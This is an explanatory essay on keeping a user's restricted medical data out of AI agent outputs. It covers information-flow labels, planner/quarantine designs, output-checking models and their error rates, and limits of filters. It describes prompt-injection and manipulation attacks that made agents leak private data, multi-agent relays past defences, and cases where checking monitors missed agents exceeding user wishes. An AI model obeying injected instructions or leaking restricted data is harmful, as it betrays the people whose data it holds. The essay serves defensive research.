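The second rule then determines what the software may send. The letter is going to {doctor}, which is a subset of {user, doctor}, so the software sends it. The leave email that gives the reason is going to {manager}, which is not a subset, so the software refuses to send it. Adding the doctor as a recipient wouldn't help, because every recipient has to be in the set. The software does send the email that gives only the date.

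The software checks labels, so the wording of the email makes no difference. If the model got "an appointment at the endocrinology clinic" from the blood test, the phrase has the same label as the diagnosis, and the software refuses both. The keyword reward that Lan and colleagues used in training would have allowed the phrase about the clinic.

A derived text's set is the intersection of its sources' sets, so it can't include anyone missing from one of them. Since the manager is not in the blood test's set, the manager can't be in the set of anything derived from it, however many steps later. Only a declassification can add a name. With a trained model, the chance of at least one leak grows with the number of replies, but here the number of replies makes no difference. This guarantee holds only if the software correctly records what each text came from and every route out has a check.

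### A planner that never reads the result

The first condition is hard to meet with a language model, because the model mixes everything in its context window and nobody can reliably say which passages influenced a particular sentence. Costa and colleagues take the cautious approach of giving each reply the combined label of everything the model has read. But once the blood test is in the context window, every later reply has the label {user, doctor}. The software would then refuse even the leave email that gives only the date, which is an example of label creep.

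To avoid this, several systems divide the work between two models, an arrangement the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model, the planner, decides which tools to use and never reads the restricted text. The other, a quarantined model, reads the text but has no tools. Costa and colleagues built one such system, FIDES, at Microsoft. If the blood test arrived as a file, FIDES could handle it as follows.

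1. A tool opens the file. The software stores the text in a variable, a named slot in its own memory, with the label {user, doctor}. The planner sees only the variable's name, say RESULT.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to write to the doctor about RESULT. The software stores the draft in a new variable, LETTER, and gives it the label {user, doctor} as well.
3. The planner makes a tool call to email LETTER to the doctor. The software replaces the name with the text, compares the address with the label, and sends the letter.
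4. For the leave email, the planner writes a message using the date, which it is allowed to read. If it tried to include RESULT or LETTER, the comparison would fail. The software would refuse the call and tell the planner, which could try again without the variable.

The planner can't hint at a diagnosis it hasn't read, but this protection is lost if the diagnosis is in the user's own message. FIDES normally labels user messages as public, though it can use other labels, and its planner reads them. To protect a pasted blood test, a product would have to remove it from the message, store it in a variable and turn the user's accompanying instruction into a label before the planner read anything.

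Sometimes the planner needs a fact from the hidden text to decide what to do next. FIDES lets it query the quarantined model with a question that has a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The label records the type of answer, and a policy can be less strict with a yes or no than with free text, which can convey more than one bit. This works well against prompt injection, since an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. It protects secrets less well, because a single bit can reveal something sensitive, such as whether a blood test is abnormal.

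CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the plan earlier, before any tool has returned data. Its planner turns the user's request into a complete Python program. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter consults a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function that inspects the call and allows or denies it, with a reason. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) that would suit the thyroid case, a policy can stop the email tool from sending text derived from private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read that data. Text in a file can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step that the planner didn't write.

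### Security and completed tasks

FIDES and CaMeL were designed to counter prompt injection, and most of the evidence about them concerns that threat. The standard test, AgentDojo, gives an agent 97 simulated tasks in an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. It hides attackers' instructions in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran the test with agents built on GPT-4o. Without policy checks, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and 21 on FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either.

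Security therefore came from the checks. The variables are meant to let the agent do more work while the checks are on, and the share of tasks it completes when it is not under attack shows how well they do this.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
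| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent on average. With OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, the difference was 16%, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. GPT-4o had often confused the names of variables or made unnecessary tool calls, so part of the performance loss from the checks should shrink as models improve.

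Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same trend when they tested CaMeL with newer models in 2026. On a set of professional tasks that an agent delegates to four specialists, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, it cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

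Figures from running CaMeL without data policies measure the benefit of separating the planner from the data, not the effect of recipient labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with and without policies. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With policies off, some injections succeeded, including 138 of 141 in one category with the model MiMo-v2.5. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could carry out whatever the file asked for, which gave an attacker control without altering the plan. The same paper reports that another design, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without reducing the number of completed tasks, so tracking information does not inevitably cause the drop seen with CaMeL.

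In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, the attacks that still worked against CaMeL all exploited the boundary between agents. In their demonstration, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, and a second passed a summary to a third with a request to send it to a colleague on Slack. The third agent treated everything it received as its user's instructions, so a command hidden in the database reached that agent's planner as a trusted request. The agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped the attacks by making agents pass data through a separate channel, with its labels attached. Data under a user's restriction needs to be passed the same way whenever one agent gives work to another.

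A user's restriction on the thyroid result needs only confidentiality labels, which track who may receive data. The systems also track integrity, meaning how far data can be trusted, and most of the reported task losses seem to come from integrity labels. These labels stop an agent from paying a bill based on a file that a stranger may have altered. Many of FIDES's failures in banking occurred because the agent had to act on a file it couldn't trust. In travel, many tools needed only a confidentiality check, no task failed that check, and the ordinary agent did as well with checks as without.

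The completion figures therefore probably exaggerate how much restrictions on recipients reduce task completion. But they are weak evidence that such restrictions work, because few of the tasks test them. In their evaluation, Costa and colleagues did not hide any data in variables on grounds of confidentiality.

### Keeping the label from one request to the next

The leave email comes forty turns after the blood test, so the label has to outlast the request that created it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system from August 2026 that saves each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description of what it is. When the user makes another request, the planner sees only the descriptions. It writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and a checker works out the label of every value in the plan before any step runs. A plan can retrieve a saved value,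 but the value keeps its original label. If the plan retrieved the blood test to explain the absence, the checker would reject it before the agent had sent anything. The descriptions need careful wording, since "thyroid test, abnormal" would reveal to the planner most of what the label protects.

SPA also covers a leak that FIDES allows. Suppose the user says, "If the result is abnormal, ask my manager for Thursday morning off." Even if the email contains only a date, a manager who knew about the instruction would learn from receiving it that the result was abnormal. FIDES tracks what goes into a message but does not track what can be inferred from the agent's decision to send it. Costa and colleagues chose this deliberately, because the stricter standard would rule out almost any public action after the agent had read something secret. In SPA, everything inside an "if" takes on the label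 of the condition. The email would have the label {user, doctor}, so the checker would reject it. Depending on what the user meant, this could protect their privacy or block an email they wanted sent.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on AgentDojo and on a version that spreads each task over several requests.

| Test | Completed tasks, labels off | Completed tasks, labels on | Successful attacks, labels off | Successful attacks, labels on |
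|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the labels had few left to stop. The labels almost halved the number of completed tasks. Girrens and Wang attribute this mainly to integrity checks, so it is again unknown how much recipient labels reduce task completion. The storage worked well. When a later request needed a result that an earlier one had saved, the agent retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with labels on, compared with 95.4% with labels off.

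### A register of private records

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) introduced FlowSeal, which comes closer to a user's restriction because its whole purpose is confidentiality. Before the agent starts work, each sensitive record goes into a private store with its owner, its category and the people who may receive it. The owner can enter these details by hand, or software can infer them from contact lists and file permissions. A summary of two records must satisfy the permissions on both. Every tool call that writes or shares something passes through an interceptor, which is ordinary code that the agent can't switch off.

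Shim and colleagues devised attacks that contain no injected commands, only requests that look like normal work. In their example, Jane's agent has access to Mark's mental health diagnosis, which Mark's former wife Emily wants. Emily creates a shared page that mixes true and false statements about Mark, and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the statements it leaves are the true ones. Even with a detailed system prompt that required the agent to check identities and obtain consent, 75.6% of the private items leaked, compared with 2.3% with FlowSeal. When Emily instead asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, FlowSeal reduced the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%.

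The agent still completed 72.4% of ordinary requests, compared with 44.7% with the detailed system prompt and 75.9% with the best of the other defences. But in tests where the owner would have agreed to disclosure if asked, it made only 32.7% of the permitted disclosures, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences. The agent tended not to ask, so a specialist whom the user wanted to add later might never receive the result, though a doctor already on the record's list wouldn't be affected.

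FlowSeal's code guarantees that a check takes place, but its low leak rate also depends partly on a language model's judgement. If a recipient is on neither the trusted list nor the blocked list, the interceptor sends the outgoing text and the relevant private records to a separate model, which returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". That model isn't shown the conversation, so Emily can't argue with it, but it can make mistakes. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that always blocked, the agent completed no harmless tasks, because every recipient in the test was unknown and the owners ignored requests for permission. With a rule that always allowed the text, 24.9% of the private items leaked in the shared-document attack.

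### Rules inside the database

Some restricted data comes from a database, which can enforce rules before the model receives anything. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) argue that databases should enforce rules about how data is used, as they already do for access, so that agent developers don't have to. They call this Data Flow Control. Under one of their sample rules, when someone with the role "Public" queries a table of individuals, the database drops every row of the answer that combines fewer than three people.

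*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes a hospital that lets a physician see customer profiles and health records separately, but forbids matching the two unless a consent record exists. An access rule couldn't express this restriction, because it depends on how the query combines the data.

Summers's software enforces such rules by rewriting the query so that the database evaluates the rule while computing the answer. For a rule against merging ethnic groups in school statistics, the rewritten query also counts the groups behind each figure and stops if there is more than one. In tests on five database systems, this added an overhead of about 0%. The more obvious method, recording which original rows contributed to every row of every answer, can slow a query by anything from 20% to a factor of 10,000. Asking a language model to check the results was far slower than rewriting the query,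 and less accurate.

These rules govern one query at a time, and Summers leaves an agent's longer sequences of actions to future work. Once a permitted answer is in the model's context window, the database can't control what the model writes. Pearson and Casassa Mont's encryption likewise can't control how a provider uses the data once it has the key. However, a database could supply the first label, which a system such as FIDES would then track.

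### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a workplace assistant, can search a user's email. An organisation can label emails as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing them. In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot was summarising such emails anyway. According to Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

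Microsoft issued a fix and maintained that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't authorised to see, according to Ada Derana's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*. TahawulTech reported that England's National Health Service, whose support site carried the notice, told the BBC that the emails' contents stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information was exposed. TechInformed found that the public incident record didn't state when the defect began or how many organisations and emails were involved, so we can't calculate how often the labels failed.

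Copilot summarised text that other software should have withheld, although the labels were correct and no one had deceived the model. A label binds only if every path to the data includes a working check, and the paths through two folders lacked one. The same gap can arise without a bug. Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, a tutorial for administrators, that a file can have the label "Highly Confidential" while no Copilot rule checks for that label.

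The Copilot fault was in one implementation and doesn't undermine the logic of intersecting sets, but users depend on implementations. A trained model tends to fail occasionally, whereas a system with a missing check can fail every time until someone notices. Nearly two weeks passed between the first customer reports and the advisory. However, engineers could trace the fault to a specific piece of code and correct it for everyone, and no one can repair a model's judgement about privacy so precisely.

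Microsoft has since extended the labels to Copilot's own output. Since July 2026, a file that Copilot generates has inherited the highest label among its sources, which applies Denning's rule for combining data in a mass-market product. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) demonstrated this with a report on an invented company takeover. Each new product also adds paths that need checks. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (Windows Forum, 2026) reported that, in December 2026, Microsoft was still planning a control to keep sensitive files and emails out of answers from Cowork, another of its AI tools, for January 2027.

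### Restrictions that fit a label, and those that don't

Labels work best for limits on who can receive data. They can limit storage too, if the software treats a memory store, a log or another company's server as a recipient. "Don't keep this" then means that the memory store isn't one of the allowed recipients. A policy can also check an expiry date at each tool call. "Not until I've told my sister" is harder because it depends on whether an earlier event has happened, and *CaMeLoT* criticises CaMeL's policies for covering only one moment at a time. Costa and colleagues think it would be straightforward to extend FIDES to check the history of an agent's actions.

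Restrictions on purpose are harder to express as labels. The set {user, doctor} is a reasonable substitute for "only for the letter to my doctor", and it even covers the user later attaching the letter to a sick-pay claim, because the letter keeps its label. But it would also let an agent mention the thyroid result to the same doctor in a message about an unpaid bill, which is not the purpose the user allowed. A system could add a purpose to each label, but it would then need a trustworthy way to establish the purpose of each message. Using the planner's own account of the purpose would mean relying on the model again.

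A restriction on form is harder still. "Summarise it, but don't quote it" permits a summary of the blood test and forbids a quotation from it, although both have the same label. A set of recipients cannot represent "don't make it sound serious".

In a plain chat, labels may have nothing to block, because the only recipient the product can identify is the user, who is in every label's set of permitted recipients. SPA can remove restricted passages from what it displays, but there would be no reason to hide the user's own test result from the user.

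Labels catch a hint that comes from the blood test, however indirect its wording, but miss the same hint if it comes from an unrestricted source. Suppose the clinic has sent a calendar invitation titled "Endocrinology, Thursday 9:00", and nobody has restricted it. An agent could copy the title into the leave email, and the software would send it because none of the text came from the blood test. Stopping that email would require reading it and working out what the manager could infer.

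## The case for checking outputs before they leave

Supporters of output checks focus on what reaches the manager, because the manager can learn about the thyroid result only that way. An output check reads the finished text, so it can block the email whether "endocrinology" came from the restricted blood test, an unrestricted calendar invitation or the model's own guess. The manager would learn the same thing in each case.

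A separate check also works with any model, because it needs the output, not the weights. If a developer accidentally damages a model's discretion through fine-tuning, as Goel and colleagues did on purpose, the check still works. It can be easy to add to an existing product, too. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) added theirs by changing one function in the loop that passes an agent's tool calls to its tools. Their check records which requirements each call meets and why it allowed or blocked the call, so an engineer can later see what went wrong.

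Asking the user to approve every email is an unreliable alternative because people stop reading such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. People probably read an email to their own manager more carefully than a computer command, but a user who has forgotten the restriction may see nothing wrong with the email.

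### Four kinds of check

Suppose the leave email explains the absence with "my thyroid result", "my condition" or "regular clinic visits". Whether a check catches the phrase depends mostly on what information the check has.

| Check | What it uses | "My thyroid result" | "My condition" | "Regular clinic visits" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or pattern matching | A list of words and formats | Caught, if "thyroid" is listed | Missed | Missed |
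| Entity recognition | Learned categories, such as diseases | Caught | Usually missed | Caught only if clinics are a category |
| Comparison of meaning | The protected item | Caught | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold |
| Second model | The dialogue, the rule and the recipient | Caught | Probably caught | Caught if the model works out the implication |

Matching is fast and predictable, and it suits data with a fixed format, such as a social security number. It works poorly on ordinary language. Adding "condition" to the list would block an email about the condition of the office printer. Kang and colleagues criticise an earlier system for reducing parts of an airline's policy to keyword lists, which fail when a customer phrases something differently.

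An entity recogniser is a model trained to mark items such as names, places and medicines. It could mark "carbimazole", a drug for an overactive thyroid, even if nobody had listed it. But it would also mark the disease in a sentence about a charity run, because it detects categories rather than this user's data. Fixed categories are also a poor guide to whether an action is permitted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a filter with built-in categories of harmful content, on 80 actions that the applicable rules forbade. The filter let 72 of them through. Such a filter classes a payment or a file transfer as harmless, whoever authorised it.

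To compare meanings, software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. It blocks an output if

similarity(output, protected item) > t,

where t is a threshold that the developer chooses. "An overactive gland" would score highly against the blood test without sharing a keyword with it. But similarity of topic is only a rough guide to what a reader could infer. "A medical appointment", which the user would probably allow, may score about the same as "regular clinic visits", which suggests a lasting illness. No threshold can then block one and allow the other.

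A second model can read the restriction and take the recipient into account, so it can allow "my thyroid result" in the letter to the doctor and block it in the email to the manager. It can also recognise that "my condition" reveals an illness. Whether that counts as mentioning the result depends on what the user meant, so it may be best to ask them.

### PolicyGuard

Kang and colleagues built PolicyGuard to make customer-service agents follow company policy, not to protect private data. It is still a useful test of the second-model approach because the verifier has to apply written rules to a whole conversation.

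1. The agent tries to change something, for example by cancelling a flight. Software intercepts the tool call before it runs.
2. The verifier, a second model, receives the call, the conversation, the full policy and a checklist for that tool. Another model wrote the checklist from the policy in advance.
3. The verifier marks each item on the checklist as met or not met and decides whether to pass or block the call.
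4. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent one to three sentences about what is missing, and the agent can try again.

The verifier needs the conversation because 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline's policy depend on something a person said or on an earlier lookup. The same booking is correct after the customer has confirmed it and wrong before. Kang and colleagues prove a simple theorem about this. Let A be the call, H the history, and p(H, A) the probability that the call is permitted given both. If a check gives each call a score from 0 to 1, and its error is the squared distance from the right answer, then leaving out the history adds at least

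E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

to its average error. Suppose an email tells the manager about the thyroid result, and in half of all such conversations the user has since lifted the restriction. With the history, a perfect check makes no error. Without it, the best possible score is 0.5 every time, for an average error of 0.25, and a more capable model can't reduce this. When Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from a version of the verifier without the checklist, it allowed none of the changes that customers legitimately needed in 104 runs.

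The test of PolicyGuard used 50 simulated airline tasks. The agent should refuse the request in 24 of them and make a change in the other 26. Each agent attempted each task four times, and the table counts a task only if all four attempts succeeded. The verifier was the same model as the agent.

| Agent | All tasks, without → with PolicyGuard | Refusals (of 24) | Changes (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
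| GPT 5.4 | 46% → 58% | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

PolicyGuard made refusals reliable without reducing the number of changes completed, although two of the agents completed few changes to begin with. ToolGuard, an earlier check that read only the details of each call, cut Sonnet's completed changes from 13 to 5. PolicyGuard helped much less in other settings. With GPT 5.4, it raised the overall score by only about one percentage point each on retail and telecom tasks.

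A separate verifier also worked better than self-review. GPT 5.4 completed 58% of the airline tasks with the verifier and 50% when it reviewed its own calls against the same policy and checklist. With the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as the verifier, it completed 52%, and the typical time per check fell from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds. Full-size verifiers added an average of 13 to 45 seconds per task, depending on the model.

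The verifier caught most of the changes it should have blocked, though the counts are small. On tasks that called for refusal, it blocked 14 of 14 attempted changes by GPT 5.4, 3 of 4 by Sonnet and 18 of 19 by Gemini. It also blocked between 36% and 55% of attempted changes on tasks that required a change. Those percentages overstate the false alarm rate, because many of the blocks correctly sent the agent back to do something it had skipped. Others were plainly wrong, as when a customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead," and the verifier blocked the change because the reply wasn't the single word "yes". Gemini had completed that task in all four attempts without PolicyGuard, but succeeded only once with it.

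PolicyGuard also checks only tool calls that change something. An agent could promise a refund in conversation, or read out a record, without triggering it. In a plain chat, where the leave email is part of a reply, a product would have to check every reply.

### How often checking models are wrong

Jing and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They wrote 50 scenarios, each placing one action in two contexts that permit it and two that forbid it, so a check that always blocked or always allowed would be right only half the time. On the 160 test cases, two of the eight checks made no mistakes. Three others each allowed 6 to 17 of the 80 forbidden actions and blocked 8 to 15 of the 80 permitted ones.

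Real access rules from public software examples were harder. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, decided 99.1% of 1,215 requests correctly. Safeguard, an OpenAI model made for applying written policies and one of the two with a perfect score on the first test, wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests. Running Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B removed the one wrong approval but blocked 171 more permitted requests, so adding a check doesn't always improve results. Jing and colleagues also found that many blocks came from unusable answers rather than decisions. The small model Qwen3.5-9B gave an unusable answer in at least 117 of 160 structured reviews. The software blocked the action each time, so a log that recorded only the blocks would have made this check look very strict and safe.

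Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for the check in Claude Code. The checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A request such as "Explain to my manager why I need the morning off" could easily be mistaken for consent to disclose restricted data.

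Miss rates depend heavily on how hard the cases are. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, a second-hand summary, reports a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode missed 81% of the forbidden actions and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. This was partly because some actions never reach the checking model, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among those that should have reached it. The difference between "a medical appointment" and "the endocrinology clinic" is similarly small.

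Even an imperfect check helps a well-trained model. For the model that leaks in one reply in a thousand, a second model that checks each reply and misses 17% of leaks would lower the chance of a leak over a thousand replies from 63% to about 16%, if the two models failed independently. They probably don't, because both may miss the same subtle hints. If ten of 10,000 emails contained leaks, a check with the error rates from Claude Code would stop about eight leaks and about 40 harmless emails. These false alarms are tolerable if a block only makes the agent redraft, as it usually does in Claude Code.

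A check catches leaks only on the route it monitors. *AgentLeak* (2026) examined 4,979 runs of multi-agent systems. In 41.7% of them, the final output was clean, but sensitive data had leaked into the agents' messages to each other or into memory. Such a leak may matter less than an email to the manager, but it still violates an instruction like "Don't keep this".

### A second copy of the secret

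A check can recognise the thyroid result in an email only if it holds the result or a description of it. A hash would be enough to find an exact copy but would miss a paraphrase, which has a different hash. Kang and colleagues point out that their verifier reads everything the customer told the agent, so the same privacy protections have to cover the verifier and its logs. The record that makes a check easy to audit may therefore contain another copy of a diagnosis the user asked the product not to keep.

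If data is withheld from the check, the checking model may have to infer what the user wants to hide. Anthropic's checking model doesn't read the results of tools, which keeps out instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file. But if the blood test arrived as a file, the model would read "an appointment at the endocrinology clinic" without having read that the user has a thyroid problem.

The check must also have access to the restriction. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, Claude Code's check enforces limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", but a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. For a lasting guarantee, Anthropic recommends writing a rule in the settings, which software applies before the checking model runs.

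### What the reader already knows

The same sentence can reveal a lot to one manager and almost nothing to another. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore measure a leak by how it changes the reader's beliefs. If the reader gives the true answer probability p₀ before reading and p₁ afterwards, the leak is

p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀).

Suppose a manager who knows little about the user thinks there is a 2% chance that the user has a thyroid problem, and reading "regular clinic visits" raises this to 4%. With natural logarithms, the leak is 0.04 × log 2, or about 0.03. A second manager knows that thyroid disease runs in the user's family and has noticed the user losing weight. The same phrase raises this manager's estimate from 30% to 60%, and the leak is about 0.42, fifteen times as large. Because the email is identical in both cases, the check can't distinguish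 them without an estimate of what each manager already believes, which the conversation may not contain.

Glukhov and colleagues also consider a check that limits the expected leak over a series of answers. Their example check randomly returns an empty reply, more often when the worst possible leak is larger. They prove that any such limit makes the model less useful, because the information that helps an attacker also helps honest users. With the leave email, this check would sometimes give the user no draft.

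### Permitted answers that add up

Several outputs can disclose a secret together although each one is harmless. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, describe a tax database in which one region, North, has a single taxpayer. Suppose an analyst may see totals but no individual's tax, and asks an agent two questions:

- Total tax for all regions: $8,412,600
- Total tax for all regions except North: $8,365,250

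The difference, $47,350, is what the taxpayer in North paid. A check on either answer alone would find only a large total. Even a rule against totals for groups of fewer than three people would allow both answers, because each covers many people.

Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct protected data in this way on six systems, making 25 attempts of each of two types per system. When the attacker planned the questions, 2 to 11 attempts succeeded against each of the four open-source agents, 3 against Google's BigQuery agent and none against Databricks. When the attacker stated only a goal and left the agent to plan the queries, 5 to 10 succeeded against each open-source agent, 3 against BigQuery and 1 against Databricks. The commercial products did better, but neither stopped every attempt.

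Wang and colleagues conclude that a check has to track everything disclosed during a session. This is feasible for totals, because software can record which people each answer covered and refuse a new answer if subtracting an old one would reveal one person's data. Prose is harder to check. One email might tell the manager that the appointment is in Building C, and another might attach a parking map that labels Building C as the endocrinology department. A check would need both emails and would have to detect what they reveal together. If the manager found the map on the hospital's website instead, the check would have no record of it. Text can also disclose information through statistical traces, such as a pattern in the choice of words, which a judge that reads for meaning can miss.

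### Can any filter recognise forbidden meaning?

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that no filter can reliably enforce a rule about meaning. They distinguish syntactic rules, such as a ban on certain words, from semantic ones, such as a ban on revealing a diagnosis. Their first argument concerns outputs that are computer programs. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, so a filter can't correctly judge every program that a model might write.

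The second argument starts from a model that can follow instructions to encode its output and a reader who may know how to decode it. For any forbidden text x and any permitted text y, some reversible code turns x into y, so y might be an encoded x. With a suitable code, "See you on Thursday" could mean that the thyroid test was abnormal. If an encoded secret is as forbidden as the secret itself, a filter without information about which codes the reader has must block y too. The same reasoning applies to every text, so the filter has to allow everything or block everything.

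Banning particular wordings doesn't stop leaks. Even if a filter allows only "Yes" and "No", a user can ask for a secret document one binary digit at a time and put it back together.

These are worst-case results, and Glukhov and colleagues discuss their limits. Real computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. A filter that reads the inputs as well as the output may find the instruction to encode, and then the second proof doesn't apply, though the answers to separate harmless requests can still reveal restricted information when combined. Most importantly for the leave email, someone has to arrange a code, and the user's assistant and the manager have none, so the likely failure is a hint in plain English. A code is a more realistic danger when an agent reads mail from strangers, since one of them could ask it to disguise what it sends back.

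In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any model there is another whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, and it doesn't depend on the reader decoding the outputs. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long time to solve. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters alone, and that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement.

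Their theorem shows that such models and standards of harm exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary products resemble them. They also accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. In an email to the manager, "my thyroid result" is easy to recognise, but "regular clinic visits" may not be. Results with real verifiers are more encouraging than the theory. PolicyGuard kept half of its improvement on the airline tasks when GPT 5.4-mini checked a larger model.

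Glukhov and colleagues suggest that developers treat filtering as a security problem and reduce risks by controlling access, without expecting perfect detection. They also describe a much stricter filter that releases only outputs from a list approved in advance. This could work well for a leave request, because a form with fields only for the date and length of the absence has nowhere to put a diagnosis. But a product limited to approved forms couldn't have written the letter to the doctor.

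## Can a plain-language request become an enforceable rule?

The user's only instruction is "Use this only for the letter to my doctor; nothing my employer sees may mention it." Before software can label the thyroid result with its permitted recipients, someone has to decide who they are. Most output checks also need a written rule. Supporters of training would have the model interpret the instruction again for each output, while supporters of rules would interpret it once, in a form that people can inspect and software can apply consistently. The argument for rules depends on how much of the user's meaning the rule keeps.

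Pearson and Casassa Mont avoided this problem with their menu of published policies, but a chat box accepts anything.

### One sentence, several possible rules

A rule needs a definite value in every field. The table gives a plausible first translation of the user's sentence and the choices behind it.

| Field | First translation | What the sentence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The assistant | Does it also bind other agents that take over part of the work? |
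| Data item | The blood test | The document, or the diagnosis wherever it appears? |
| Action | Disclose | Does a hint count as a mention? |
| Recipient | Allow the doctor, forbid the employer | Is a colleague the employer? |
| Condition | Only in the letter | Does a follow-up letter to the same doctor count? |
| Expiry | None | Does it end when the letter goes, when the manager finds out, or never? |

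The simplest way to identify the employer is by its email domain, but a rule that blocks the whole domain would stop the user from telling a close friend at work. A rule that blocks only the manager and the personnel department would allow this, though the company may be able to read the friend's work email on its server. The user wrote "sees", which favours the stricter rule, but probably wasn't thinking about mail servers.

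Which data item the user means also determines which mechanism can enforce the rule. If "this" means the document, a label on the document is enough. If it means the diagnosis, the rule also covers the clinic's calendar invitation and anything the user types about being ill, so enforcing it requires checking the content of the text.

Even "my employer" can come to mean a different company. If the user starts a new job in March, a rule that names the old company won't stop the new manager from receiving the result. Mentioning the employer is also redundant if "only" is taken literally, because the first half of the sentence already excludes the employer. A translator that assumes people don't repeat themselves might therefore write a rule that blocks only the employer and allows the result to go to the user's sister.

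### Languages that could hold the rule

Several existing languages could store the finished rule. XACML, a long-established standard for access control, and the newer languages Rego and Cedar let software decide whether a particular person may perform a particular action on a particular resource. ODRL, a web standard that grew out of licences for digital content, expresses permissions, prohibitions and duties. Its vocabulary includes recipients, purposes and dates, so it is probably the closest match for a user's restriction. In Cedar, the prohibition might look like this:

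```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"sendEmail", resource)
when { context.sources.contains("blood-test") &&
       context.recipient in Group::"employer" };
```

This rule blocks an email if the blood test is one of its sources and the recipient belongs to the group "employer". Someone still has to put addresses in that group, and other software has to record the email's sources. One of Summers's database rules stops a tax agent from deducting more than half the cost of a meal. That rule can be exact because the database already records which expenses are meals and what they cost, whereas a chat has no record of who the employer is.

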